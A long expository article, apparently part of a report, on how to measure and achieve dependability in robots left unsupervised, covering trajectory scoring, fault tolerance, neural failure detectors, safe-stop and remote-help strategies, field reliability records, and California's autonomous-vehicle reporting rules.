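*NC* stands for no at-fault collision and *DAC* for staying in the drivable area. The fraction averages time to collision, progress and comfort. *Driving on Registers* (2026) notes that a zero on any of the multiplied terms makes the whole score zero, while good progress can make up for poor comfort. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), *NC* is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user and 0.5 after one with a static object, and the lowest value at any time step is used. The robot that knocked down the patient would score 0 however briefly it touched them. But NAVSIM then averages the scores across scenes, so a car that drives perfectly in 99 scenes and hits a cyclist in the hundredth still gets 0.99.

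Engineers can also score a trajectory by its worst moment. They can write a rule such as "always stay at least 50 centimetres from people" in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on changing quantities. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains how to calculate a margin, called robustness, that is positive if the robot keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The margin for an "always" rule is the lowest value over time, and the margin for several rules joined by "and" is the lowest among them, as the formulas in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) show. A robot whose closest approach to anyone is one metre has a margin of +50 centimetres, and one that touches a patient once has a margin of −50 centimetres, even if it kept the rule for the previous thousand hours.

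A minimum has the opposite weakness, because it is the same whether the robot spends a second or an hour too close to people. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) lists many alternatives, including averages and measures that combine how badly and how long a robot breaks a rule. Its planner ranks rules by priority instead of weighting them, which is closer to what Rüdiger and colleagues wanted in 2007 when they put safety first. A hospital could likewise compare robots on harm first, and use the average deviation only to choose among those that had harmed nobody.

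### Who sets the scale

Rüdiger and colleagues say that $w_{dev}$ depends on the system's dependability requirements, but they give no procedure for choosing it. The chapter plots the deviation for $w_{dev}$ values of 1, 0.8 and 0.4. If these are in metres, a robot that drives 40 centimetres off course all night scores 0.85, 0.78 or 0.37, respectively. Two manufacturers could each choose a value in good faith for their own robot and get scores that mean different things, yet the chapter concludes that the measure makes it easy to compare systems with different missions.

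*Behavior Based Dependability Estimation* replaces $w_{dev}$ with the mission's own value, so the error becomes relative. This works badly for positions, because the score would depend on where somebody had put the map's origin. With the paper's other constant, *a*, set to 1, an error of 40 centimetres gives a deviation of 0.15 at one metre from the origin and 0.002 at ten metres. At the origin, the formula divides by zero.

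Atkinson, Barth and Falcone, at the same workshop as Wagner, Atkinson and Badreddin, argued that a single dependability number is "of little value" without the factors that produced it, meaning the test cases, their order and the rules for judging results. Anyone reporting this score would have to include at least $w_{dev}$, the weights, the length of the mission and the boundary of the safe area.

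### When there is more than one right way

If a patient steps out of a side room, the robot should brake or swerve, but either response takes it off its mission trajectory and lowers its position score. A robot that hits the patient while keeping exactly to its route and schedule has no position deviation. The safe area could prevent this only if it moved with the people in the corridor, but in the simulations it consists of a hallway's walls or a range of speeds.

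Research on self-driving cars suggests that closeness to a reference path can be a poor guide to safety, even in ordinary traffic. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compared the plans of a driving model called VaVAM with the paths of human drivers. The median distance between them was 1.2 metres in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in episodes that the model completed. Small corrections to the plans of a second model, UniAD, took them slightly further from the human route and raised its driving score by 9.5 points. These distances are for planned paths, while Rüdiger and colleagues score the path that the robot actually takes, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it makes it risky to assume that less deviation means safer driving.

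Rüdiger and colleagues partly allow for the robot's choice between behaviours. If several are available, they calculate the future part of the score from the one with the smallest deviation. This assumes the robot will pick that one, and all the behaviours are still measured against the same mission.

*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a Waymo driving dataset that provides three reference trajectories for each situation, each with a human rating from 0 to 10. A plan that stays within a certain distance of a reference gets that reference's rating, and beyond that distance the score decays exponentially. Only the best match counts, so a car can score well by either waiting behind a parked van or pulling round it. No plan can score below 4, which makes the scale poor for spotting dangerous driving.

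Three references may be enough for five seconds of driving, but they are too few for a delivery robot's night in a hospital, because the robot can visit the wards in many orders, take either lift, and wait for a trolley or go round it. Its users care whether the blood reaches the laboratory in time, and a designer could write an acceptability function for that without prescribing a route.

When a mission prescribes a single trajectory, the score is a better measure of automation than of autonomy. *Behavior Based Dependability Estimation* defines a system as autonomous when its past trajectory completely determines its future, which is standard in the mathematics of dynamical systems. A cart on a magnetic strip comes close to this and would probably score very well. A robot that changes its route because ward 6 has called for an antibiotic doesn't meet the definition, and it loses points for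 the change unless somebody rewrites its mission.

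## Detecting and recovering from failures without an attendant

An attendant who follows a delivery robot notices when something goes wrong, gets the robot going again and tries to stop the problem from recurring. Without an attendant, the robot has to do this itself, which engineers call fault tolerance. Lussier and colleagues divide fault tolerance into error detection, error handling (removing the wrong internal state) and fault handling (keeping the fault from becoming active again).

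The hospital's older delivery robot keeps its wheel count in a short counter, and when the count rolls over, the robot's position estimate is forty metres out. Only some of the standard detection mechanisms would catch this error.

### Noticing the error

Duplication and comparison, which engineers used on the first electronic computers, catches a burnt-out chip as long as the same fault doesn't affect both units at once. But if the robot had two identical computers, their short counters would roll over at the same instant, and the computers would agree on the wrong position. Catching a design fault requires two units with different designs, such as one that counts wheel turns and one that matches laser scans to the map.

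A watchdog is a timer that a program has to keep resetting. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and triggers an alarm or a restart. RoboX, an interactive mobile robot that Lussier and colleagues describe, has watchdogs on its critical functions. A watchdog wouldn't help with the short counter, because the counting program is still running and delivers its wrong answer on time.

A plausibility check tests whether a value is possible. RoboX has one for its maximum speed, and a similar check would catch the rollover, since no hospital robot can move forty metres between two readings. It would miss the gradual drift from worn wheels, because the robot never appears to move too fast.

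These checks run while the robot works. Lussier and colleagues also describe checks that run while service is suspended, to look for errors that haven't yet caused a failure. The delivery robot could run such a check on its dock, whose map position is known. If it compared its estimated position with the dock's coordinates before every errand, it would find both the rollover and the gradual drift.

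### Getting back to work

After detecting the error, the robot can handle it in one of three ways. Rollback, the most popular, returns the software to a state saved before the error. Suppose the robot last saved its state ten metres from the dock. Restoring the software doesn't move the robot back, so the restored position is ten metres from the dock even if the robot has since moved. The restored count is also just below its limit and will soon roll over again. Lussier and colleagues add that rollback takes time and resources and is poorly suited to hard real-time deadlines.

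In rollforward, the robot looks for a new state from which it can carry on, perhaps with reduced service. It could stop, work out its position from a laser scan and start a fresh count from there. This works well here, but it would fail in a long corridor where each ten-metre stretch of wall looks the same.

Compensation uses spare information to cancel the error. If the robot estimates its position separately from its wheels, laser scanner and camera, and always takes the middle value, the forty-metre error has no effect and the robot doesn't slow down. However, all three have to run all the time. The disagreement may also go unnoticed, in which case the robot drives on with only two good estimates, and taking the middle value may not remove the next error.

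The wheel counter is still too short, so the robot has to handle the fault when it occurs. It first diagnoses whether the wheels or the laser scanner are wrong. A fall from the highest possible count to zero is strong evidence that the wheel count is wrong. The robot then isolates the wheel count by ignoring it, reconfigures itself to navigate by laser alone, and restarts. Trinh, Cürüklü and Ekström, who are developing a framework for dependable robot control at Mälardalen University in Sweden, run several modules in parallel so that another can immediately replace one that fails. They want the robot to choose the replacement before the failure, because afterwards may be too late.

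The robot could also restart the counting program, which would give it another 25 kilometres, as happened when the staff used to switch it off each morning. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, list retrying, restarting and rebooting as successive ways to get past software faults that only rare conditions trigger. The fault stays in the program, though, until a programmer removes it.

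Engineers can also limit how far an error spreads. RoboX has one processor for navigation and obstacle avoidance and another for speech and face tracking, so a crash in the speech program needn't affect the steering.

### A checker between the planner and the motors

Lussier and colleagues work at LAAS, a French research laboratory in Toulouse that has developed a layered architecture for robots. Its robots include Rackham, a tour guide at the city's space museum.

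The top layer makes decisions, using one program, IxTeT, to plan and another, OpenPRS, to carry out the plan step by step. The bottom layer consists of modules that operate hardware such as the motors, the scanner and the drawer lock. The Request and Resource Checker (R2C) sits between the two layers. It checks every request from OpenPRS against the robot's current state and rejects any that would break rules the developers set in advance. For example, if OpenPRS asked the lock module to open the drawer while the robot was moving, R2C would reject the request.

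This is a version of the "safety bag", which intercepts requested actions and blocks the unsafe ones. Lussier and colleagues trace the idea to an electronic railway signalling system. A safety bag doesn't have to plan a good night's work, so it can be much simpler than the planner and easier to check. It also works whatever causes the bad request, whether a programming mistake, a bad plan or a porter pressing the wrong button.

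A safety bag can still approve an unsafe request if its information is wrong. Suppose a hospital allows the drawer to open only outside the ward to which the parcel is addressed, in this case ward 6. When the wheel count rolls over, the position estimate places the robot at ward 6 while it is at ward 2. If the safety bag uses the same estimate, it lets the drawer open. It needs a separate source of position information, such as a tag on each ward door. A safety bag that only blocks requests also cannot help when the robot has stopped making them and is standing in front of a fire door.

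### Faults and unforeseen situations

A robot can also fail when all its parts are working, because something happens that its designers didn't expect. Lussier and colleagues define robustness as the ability to deliver correct service in adverse situations that arise from an uncertain environment and that nobody has explicitly listed, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in the light. They distinguish it from fault tolerance, which is the ability to deliver correct service despite faults in the robot's own resources, such as a flat tyre or a broken sensor.

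If a delivery robot's scanner breaks, an identical spare solves the problem. But if the scanner can't detect a mirrored lift door, an identical spare can't either, and the robot needs a different kind of sensor, such as a bumper. Planning also makes robots more robust. When a bed blocks the corridor, the robot can repair its plan by replacing the steps that no longer work, or stop and make a new plan from where it is.

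Lussier and colleagues admit that a fault in the robot is hard to tell apart in practice from a difficulty in its surroundings, especially for sensors. A scanner that detects no echo may be broken or may be pointing at a mirror. A robot that mistakes one for the other might switch off a working scanner or keep driving with a broken one.

### Two planners instead of one

The planner can also contain design faults, which are hard to detect. Comparing the output of two planners doesn't work, because two correct planners may order a night's errands differently. Powell and colleagues, also at LAAS, describe a system that instead uses a second planner as a replacement. A coordinating program called FTplan requests a plan from one planner and switches to the other when it detects an error. If both fail in a row from the same starting state, FTplan reports to the operator that the mission has failed,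 so that the robot can go into a safe state. Otherwise it will return to a planner that failed earlier, since an obstacle can make even a correct plan fail.

One proposal includes four ways to detect errors. A watchdog catches a planner that takes too long. A plan analyser checks the finished plan before the robot starts on it. A third program notices when an action in the plan fails, and a fourth checks whether the robot has really achieved its goals. Its designers built a prototype with all of these except the plan analyser, which they considered a research topic in its own right.

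The test used a simulated planetary rover that had to photograph rocks, send data to an orbiter during fixed time windows and return to its starting point. Both planners used the IxTeT engine, but each had its own model of the rover and its possible actions. One model was mature and described positions by coordinates, while the other was new and used named places, so it required different algorithms.

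To imitate programming mistakes, the researchers used a software tool to make 28 small changes, or mutations, to the mature model. They ran each faulty version in four worlds with different obstacles and on four missions of increasing difficulty. They repeated each of the 16 combinations three times, for 48 runs per fault, because small differences in timing could change the outcome. They then compared a rover that had only the faulty model with one that could also switch to the second model.

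The second model reduced the proportion of failed missions by 41 percent in the three easier worlds and by 29 percent over all four. In the hardest world, which had many long thin obstacles, even a planner without faults often found no solution. *Fault tolerant planning*, an article on the same approach, reports greatly improved reliability with no significant effect on performance.

The rover with two models and a fault still performed worse than a rover with one model and no fault. Without a plan analyser, FTplan detected most bad plans only when the rover failed to carry them out, and by then some goals could be impossible to achieve. A delivery robot would have the same problem if it detected a bad plan only after taking the blood samples to the wrong floor.

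The experiment also favors the second model, because the researchers injected faults only into the first. In real software, two teams can misunderstand the same requirement, and Powell and colleagues name related faults as a main cause of failure in systems that rely on different versions of a program. The 41 percent therefore reflects the benefit of a sound replacement, and one with faults of its own would presumably achieve less. A replacement also adds to development costs. For one real fault-tolerant software system, Powell and colleagues cite an increase of 42 to 71 percent, not counting the work on requirements.

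### When the controller is a neural network

Many newer robots have no explicit plan to analyse. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the tray", and outputs movement commands. If it closes the gripper beside the cup and moves the empty gripper to the tray, its commands still arrive on time and within the speed limit, so neither a watchdog nor a speed check reacts. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeed in as many as 80 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30 to 60 percent of attempts at unfamiliar tasks.

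*SAFE* describes a small second network that computes a failure score from the large model's internal activity at every step. The idea is that this activity looks similar whenever the robot is failing, whatever the task. For tests on a real arm, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each of 13 tasks, and kept three tasks out of training to see whether the detector worked on them too.

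A method called conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold. It uses records of how the score changes during successful attempts to choose a threshold that at most a set share of new successful attempts should cross. If that share is 5 percent and a hospital robot makes twenty successful pick-ups a night, it should raise at most about one false alarm a night on average. Because the threshold is based only on successful attempts, the method doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

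Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to reduce false alarms by requiring two warning signs. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the camera images have been unfamiliar for a while and uncertainty in the controller's actions has also been high. An unfamiliar tablecloth alone doesn't trigger an alarm if uncertainty about how to pick up the cup remains low. FIPER needs no examples of failure, which is useful when a failure would break the robot.

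In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach, with a detector that raises an alarm if either of two signs appears. One part of the detector judges whether the current image looks like a failure. The other predicts the result of the robot's next few actions and judges whether that looks like a failure. They tested it on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, and ran other detectors, including FIPER, on the same recordings.

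Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a detector catches and the share of successes that it does not flag. A coin toss scores 50 percent. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 90 percent on plates, 80 on cubes and 71 on cloth, while FIPER's was 76, 80 and 51. A score of 80 percent could mean that the detector misses 20 percent of failures and raises false alarms on 20 percent of successes, or that it misses 5 percent and raises false alarms on 35 percent.

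These robots failed in a quarter to a half of their attempts. A detector with the same error rates would be much less useful on a robot that rarely fails. Suppose a hospital robot makes 1,000 pick-ups and fails at 10 of them. A detector that misses a fifth of failures and wrongly flags a fifth of successes would catch 8 of the failures and raise 198 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 26 would be real. As a robot becomes more reliable, its detector must become more accurate too, or most of the robot's stops will be for false alarms.

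An alarm can also come at the wrong time. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, point out that *SAFE* labels every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, including the beginning, when the robot was still doing well. In their examples, this makes alarms come too early or too late. They went through simulated attempts frame by frame, marked when the robot first clearly went wrong, and trained a detector on a small share of these labels. Given one failed and one successful attempt at an unfamiliar task, the detector gave the failed one the higher failure score about 80 percent of the time for a controller called π0, but only 50 to 56 percent of the time for another, OpenVLA. When they failed, π0 tended to repeat a grasp that hadn't worked, while OpenVLA often stopped moving.

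The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the robot works in conditions like those used to set the threshold. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a real arm with clutter, different lighting and new objects. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. For π0, the *SAFE* detector scored 0.41, averaged over a range of thresholds. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data raised this to 0.54, still below the 0.73 it would have scored by raising an alarm on every attempt.

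That comparison is a little unfair, because F1 doesn't count correct decisions to leave a successful robot alone, and most of these attempts failed. With a second controller, the improved detector beat the constant alarm, 0.81 to 0.77. A hospital should still take the problem seriously, because if it calibrates a detector during the day and dims the corridor lights at 10 p.m., the conditions change just as the staff go home.

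These experiments mostly stopped at detecting failures. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms but did not let them change the robot's behaviour, and Ma and colleagues left intervention and recovery to future work. *SAFE* describes a set-up in which, after an alarm, either the robot abandons the task or a human takes over.

### Stopping, recovering or calling for help

The simplest response to an alarm is a safe stop, but a robot that halts at every doubtful reading is safe and useless.

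Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* describes the common practice of having a spacecraft put itself into a "safe mode" when it detects a fault. NASA's Kepler spacecraft entered safe mode several times because of sensor noise, when nothing was wrong. Bringing a spacecraft out of safe mode can require a command from the ground and, if that doesn't work, a new sequence of commands or even new flight software.

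One remedy is to react only if a reading stays beyond its limit for some time. Suppose the delivery robot's scanner takes ten readings a second and one in 1,000 falsely shows an obstacle. A robot that stops at every such reading will stop about once every 100 seconds. If it waits for three in a row, and the false readings are independent, it will stop needlessly about once in three years. Waiting delays each stop by a fifth of a second, in which a robot moving at a metre per second travels another 20 centimetres. That extra distance is acceptable in an empty corridor but not next to a patient on crutches. Waiting also doesn't help with a smear on the scanner, which produces false readings one after another.

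Some machines can't stop safely. An airliner has to keep flying, and Bajwa recommends that a spacecraft be able to "fail operational", meaning it continues through critical events despite a fault. Powell and colleagues explain how the Airbus A320 does this with computers that each stop when they detect a fault. Each flight control computer runs two different programs on the same inputs and cuts off its own output if they disagree. It also sends regular messages to show that it is working. When these cease, another computer takes over, so the system remains available even though each computer gives up availability for safety. The computers that control the aircraft's pitch come in two types from different manufacturers, so they run four different programs between them.

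A hospital could buy a second delivery robot for the same reason, but that robot couldn't take a blood sample out of a locked drawer in the first. For most robots, the practical alternatives to a safe stop are recovering alone or calling a remote helper who can look through the robot's cameras and tell it what to do.

Suppose the robot meets something it can't interpret ten times a night, perhaps a trolley across the corridor or a lift that doesn't respond. If it stops until morning each time, its shift will usually end within the first hour or two. If it always tries to recover alone, and one attempt in 1,000 hurts somebody, perhaps by pushing the trolley into a patient, there will be an injury about every 100 nights. If it stops and calls a helper who needs three minutes per call, it loses half an hour a night and is probably much safer, as long as the helper can see what is happening.

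A sensible robot would retry the lift by itself, because a failed retry does no harm, but stop and call for help with the trolley. If the call didn't get through, it would stay where it was. This works only for failures the robot detects. The robot that unlocks its drawer outside the wrong ward doesn't call anyone, because its software has detected no fault.

Better self-recovery reduces the helper's work much more than it reduces the need for a helper. If the robot learns to solve nine of its ten problems safely, the helper's work falls from thirty minutes a night to three. But the remaining call could come at any time between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., so somebody still has to be awake for all eight hours. The hospital can spread the cost by having one person take calls from many robots. At three minutes per robot, one helper could in theory look after 160, but couldn't keep up if the wireless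 network failed and they all stopped at once.

A hospital robot with a helper on call is still supervised, so its unsupervised time is zero even if a month passes without a call. To leave the robot unsupervised overnight, the hospital has to have no helper on call and accept that on some mornings staff will find the robot stuck with the night's blood samples undelivered.

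## How long robots have run without help in practice

Field records give a rough idea of how often a robot left alone, such as a hospital delivery robot running overnight, will get stuck. However, most of the detailed records are at least ten years old, and the teams that kept them defined failure differently.

### Search robots and museum guides

Robots for urban search and rescue, and for soldiers fighting in cities, were unreliable in the early 2000s. In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) gathered 44 examples of failures from 13 studies and put the mean time between failures at 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. At a 5 percent risk, the formula for the permitted time gives 18 minutes without supervision if the mean is 6 hours, and about an hour if it is 20. Changing the criteria for a failure can therefore, on its own, more than triple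 the permitted time.

Many of these failures were minor if somebody was there to fix them. In one group of cases, people could repair two thirds of them in the field. But in another study, 94 percent of failures stopped the robot's task until somebody finished the repair, so a robot on its own would have stayed where it was. In other data from the same period, mobile robots averaged 8 hours between failures and were available less than 50 percent of the time, so the average failure must have kept a robot out of action for more than 8 hours.

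Some of the causes of failure would not affect a robot that works alone. Carlson lists limited radio range and operators' slips among the common problems, and both matter mainly when a person drives the robot remotely. Others, such as unstable control systems and a chassis built for a narrow range of conditions, would be worse with nobody there.

Museums are easier for robots to operate in than collapsed buildings. *Design, Implementation and Exploitation of a New Fully Autonomous Tour Guide Robot*, by Siegwart, Arras and colleagues, lists several early museum guides. Rhino ran for a week and covered 19 kilometres, and Minerva ran for two weeks and covered 44 kilometres. Both relied on external computers to work out their location, so they needed a working radio link.

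A third guide, Sage, lasted for more than half a year and 323 kilometres. *The Mobot Museum Robot Installations* (Nourbakhsh, Kunz and Willeke, 2003) describes the series of four robots it belonged to, which together accumulated more than seven years of operation over five years. Sage's builders made its job easier by putting up coloured markers for navigation and keeping it to a fixed set of one-way routes. If something was in the way, it stopped. Like the cart on its magnetic strip, Sage probably owed much of its endurance to having few decisions to make.

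### One exhibition, four failure rates

Eleven RoboX robots, the tour guides with separate computers for speech and steering, worked for 159 days at Expo.02, the Swiss national exhibition in 2002. *Robox at Expo.02* (Siegwart, Arras and colleagues, 2003) reports that they met 686,000 visitors in about 315 square metres and drove 3,315 kilometres. They navigated without artificial markers and chose their own routes through the crowd.

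The builders defined a failure as any problem that required human intervention, except when a visitor pressed the emergency button or a robot stopped too close to an object and needed a push from the staff. They called a failure critical if it stopped the robot until somebody intervened. Over 13,313 hours of operation, they recorded 4,086 critical failures, most of them on the Windows computer that ran the speech and facial expressions. The average time between failures depends on which failures one counts.

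| Failures included | Number | Hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| All critical failures | 4,086 | 3.3 |
| All except those of the speech computer | 870 | 15 |
| Only those of the navigation computer | 694 | 19 |
| Only those of the navigation computer, without "lost" robots | 190 | 70 |

A robot was lost when it no longer knew its position, usually because visitors or untrained staff had pushed it without disconnecting its motors. The builders reasonably say that these cases aren't software errors, but people push robots in hospitals too, and a lost robot needs rescuing whoever is to blame. A hospital whose robot doesn't talk could perhaps use the 15-hour figure, but it has no good reason to use the 70-hour one.

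The robots became more reliable during the exhibition, but the published figures differ on how much. Siegwart and colleagues' journal article gives a mean time between failures of 8.6 hours after the first four weeks, while their workshop paper gives 4.6 hours from the fourth week on. The lower figure fits the totals better. In the first three weeks, the robots failed every 1.4 hours, which accounts for about 1,700 of the 4,086 critical failures. The rest, spread over the remaining 10,900 hours, come to one every 4.6 hours. With ten robots running, the staff had to step in about 25 times a day.

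With a mean of 4.6 hours between failures, the robots could run unsupervised for 14 minutes at a 5 percent risk of failure. They made decisions autonomously, planning their own paths, finding their position in a dense crowd and choosing the next exhibit according to visitors' wishes, but they still needed an attendant in the building.

### Robots that ran for weeks

A RoboX needed about 12 hours of charging after 12 hours of work. The robots in STRANDS, a European research project, could dock and recharge by themselves, so a single run could last much longer. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports on four deployments, two in offices with the security company G4S and two in a large care home in Vienna. The robots checked whether fire doors were open, looked for unusual events, guided visitors and accompanied walking therapy.

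The project used two measures. Total system lifetime is how long a robot stays available for autonomous operation. It resets to zero if the robot can't recover from a failure or needs unrequested help that ordinary users on site couldn't easily give. Autonomy percentage is the time the robot spends actively performing tasks, divided by the time it is allowed to operate, which was usually office hours. The project included the second measure because a robot that does nothing can easily achieve a long lifetime.

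| Deployment | Runs | Total time | Longest run | Autonomy percentage | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care 2014 | 18 | 20 days 19 hours | 7 days 3 hours | 39% | 27.9 km |
| Security 2014 | 18 | 21 days | 6 days 19 hours | 18% | 20.6 km |
| Care 2015 | 5 | 27 days 8 hours | 15 days 6 hours | 54% | 23.4 km |
| Security 2015 | 2 | 35 days 3 hours | 28 days | 51% | 44.3 km |

The robots' average run grew from 28 hours in 2014 to 214 hours in 2015. Most failures in 2014 came from software that crashed or locked up. For 2015, the team made crashed components restart automatically, watched for components that sent too few messages, and kept testing the whole system in simulation and on recorded data. The robots also reset their estimated position whenever they were on the charging station.

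The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. A decorator ended one of the other six runs in 2015 by switching the robot off. The remaining failures came from bugs in the team's software and from problems with things like USB drivers, power cables and the network. An operator who wants to leave a robot alone for a month should probably worry about these ordinary faults first.

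A robot with an autonomy percentage of 51 was busy for about half of its permitted hours and spent the rest charging, waiting or broken down. The figure doesn't measure how many of its own decisions the robot made or how often it needed help. Hawes and colleagues also point out that neither measure covers the quality of the service. For example, a robot that spent all day checking the wrong fire doors would have an autonomy percentage of 100.

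The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon University covered much more distance in total, but in much shorter runs. *The STRANDS Project* reports that they travelled 1,006 kilometres in about 1,280 hours over three years, in 3,199 separate runs that averaged less than half an hour. They couldn't charge themselves, so even an exceptional run would have lasted only hours. A run could also end because the robot had finished its job, such as delivering a parcel. The average run length is therefore not a mean time to failure.

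Biswas and Veloso (2016), in *The 1,000-km challenge*, attribute the CoBots' "continuous robust performance" to the robots' algorithms. The robots also asked people for help with things they couldn't do, an approach the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute describes as symbiotic autonomy. This is sensible in a university building during the day, but a hospital robot that relied on it at 3 a.m. might struggle to find someone to ask.

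These results are now old, and later researchers have built on them. In *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018), a survey, the longest uninterrupted runs of the two systems that attempted continuous operation are 28 days for STRANDS and 13 days for the robotics company Willow Garage. In *Sobi*, Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (2021) adopted total system lifetime for a guide robot that monitors its own components and restores the ones that fail. In a 16-day indoor deployment, Sobi patrolled 66.6 kilometres and drove for an average of 5.5 hours each weekday. It covered about four kilometres a day, compared with just over one for the STRANDS robot in its longest deployment, so Sobi drove farther in 16 days than the STRANDS robot did in 35.

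### From a 28-day run to a night alone

The longest of the 43 runs in the 2015 STRANDS deployments lasted 28 days, or 672 hours, and the longest of many runs is usually far above the average. Suppose a hospital buys a similar robot to make deliveries from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. If it used 672 hours as the mean time to failure, it would calculate that it could leave the robot unsupervised for 34 hours at a 5 percent risk of failure, which is probably an overestimate.

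A better estimate uses all seven of the 2015 runs, which lasted 1,499 hours in total. Six of them ended in a failure, not counting the decorator. That is one failure per 250 hours, which allows 12.8 hours without supervision and easily covers the night. The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant and that the robot would fail as often in the hospital as it did in the offices and the care home. It also treats an hour on the dock as equal to an hour in the corridor, which is acceptable for a crashed driver or a network fault because these can happen in either place.

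When something presses the bumper of a STRANDS robot, a hardware cut-off stops it from driving, and the robot asks people nearby to push it clear. In the 2015 deployments, the robots recovered this way 177 times. None of these pushes counted as ending a run, because anyone on site could give one. But each was an intervention in the sense of a human act needed to rescue a robot during its work.

The robots needed a push about every 380 metres over the 67.7 kilometres they covered in 2015. At that rate, the hospital's robot would need about 26 pushes a night if it drove ten kilometres, as the older one does. If the chance of needing a push is the same for every metre, the robot's risk of needing one would reach 5 percent after only 20 metres, or about a minute at its average speed.

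The record supports trusting the robot for nearly 13 hours in a building where people are willing to push it, but for only a minute where nobody is around. The second figure is too low for a hospital at night, because empty corridors have fewer people to bump into. But even if the robot needed a push only a tenth as often, it would have only about a 7 percent chance of getting through the night without one. The hospital could program it to back away by itself after a bump, though the cut-off is presumably there in case the robot has just hit a person.

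The same data give a rough estimate of the robots' coverage. Besides the 177 pushes, the robots recovered 707 times after failing to find a path and 16 times after getting stuck on carpet. Six other failures ended runs, so the robots overcame 900 of 906 problems, or 99.3 percent. Without the pushes, they would have overcome at most 723, or 80 percent. The true figure is lower, because robots that couldn't find a path sometimes also asked for help after waiting and retracing their steps had failed.

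### California's disengagement reports

A self-driving car being tested has a person in the driver's seat who can take over at any moment. For years, California required companies to report disengagements, the occasions when the car left autonomous mode, and people compared companies by the miles driven between disengagements. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

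Suppose two companies each test their cars for 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they see a school bus or feel uneasy. They take over 100 times, preventing two crashes. The second tells its drivers to wait until the last moment. They take over ten times, preventing five crashes. The second company reports 10,000 miles per disengagement and the first only 1,000, but without drivers to take over, the second company's cars would have crashed two and a half times as often as the first's.

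Nobody knows how many crashes the drivers prevented, because once a driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. A company can replay the situation in a simulator, but the result depends on how well the simulator imitates the car and everyone around it. Publishing takeover counts for comparison also gives test drivers a reason to hesitate before taking over. Companies can further improve their figures by choosing easy roads, as Gyagenda and Roth complained.

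California has now abolished disengagement reports. The California DMV says it dropped them because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. The new rules were approved on 28 April 2026, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), with some provisions taking effect later. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in April 2018.

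Companies must instead report takeovers prompted by a malfunction, or by a decline in how well the self-driving system works, that is serious enough to make its share of the driving unreliable. The regulations call this a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The first company in the example would no longer have to report a takeover for a school bus that its car was handling well.

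The new count has a weakness the old one didn't, because somebody has to judge whether a malfunction was the reason a car left autonomous mode. Under the old count, anyone could check from a log whether the car had left that mode. Suppose a car with no broken parts fails to recognise a cyclist carrying a ladder, and the driver brakes. One engineer might call this a malfunction, while another might say that the system worked as designed in a situation nobody had foreseen. In Lussier and colleagues' terms, the first engineer sees a fault and the second sees a lack of robustness. A company that takes the second view would have fewer failures to report. Companies and other interested parties had asked for the change, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine deactivations, so their interpretation of the definition is worth watching.

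For cars with nobody inside to take over, the more useful figure may be how often they get stuck. Companies will have to provide data on immobilizations, hard braking and system failures, according to *California sets rules for driverless trucking* in the trade publication CCJ. The California DMV also requires data on miles travelled and has expanded collision reporting. Dividing miles by immobilizations would give roughly the distance a car covers before it needs rescuing.

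Even this figure could leave out a lot of human help. The department's definition of an immobilization applies only to cars in a driverless configuration. It refers to manual intervention, which includes a person getting in and driving the car, or a remote driver supporting a car that has no manual controls. In the industry's vocabulary, a remote assistant gives the car information or advice without driving it. If a driverless taxi stops at roadworks and an assistant tells it within a minute which lane to use, the stop may not count as an immobilization, even though the taxi needed help.

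### Learned controllers and demonstrations

Researchers usually report a success rate per attempt for robots with learned controllers, which has to be converted before it can be compared with figures in hours. The table starts at 90 percent, the top of the range that *SAFE* gives for familiar tasks. For each success rate, it shows how many attempts in a row a robot could make before its risk of at least one failure exceeded 5 percent, assuming that attempts are independent and take a minute each.

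| Success rate per attempt | Attempts at a 5% risk | Unsupervised time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | None |
| 99% | 5 | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 51 | 51 minutes |
| 99.99% | 512 | 8.5 hours |

A robot that fails one attempt in ten exceeds the limit on its first attempt, and a robot that must work through an eight-hour night can fail only about once in 10,000 attempts. Each attempt can be less reliable if the robot can notice a failure and try again. Three independent tries at each object raise a success rate of 90 percent to 99.9 percent. But the tries may not be independent, and a robot that repeats a failed grasp, as π0 tended to, gains nothing from trying again.

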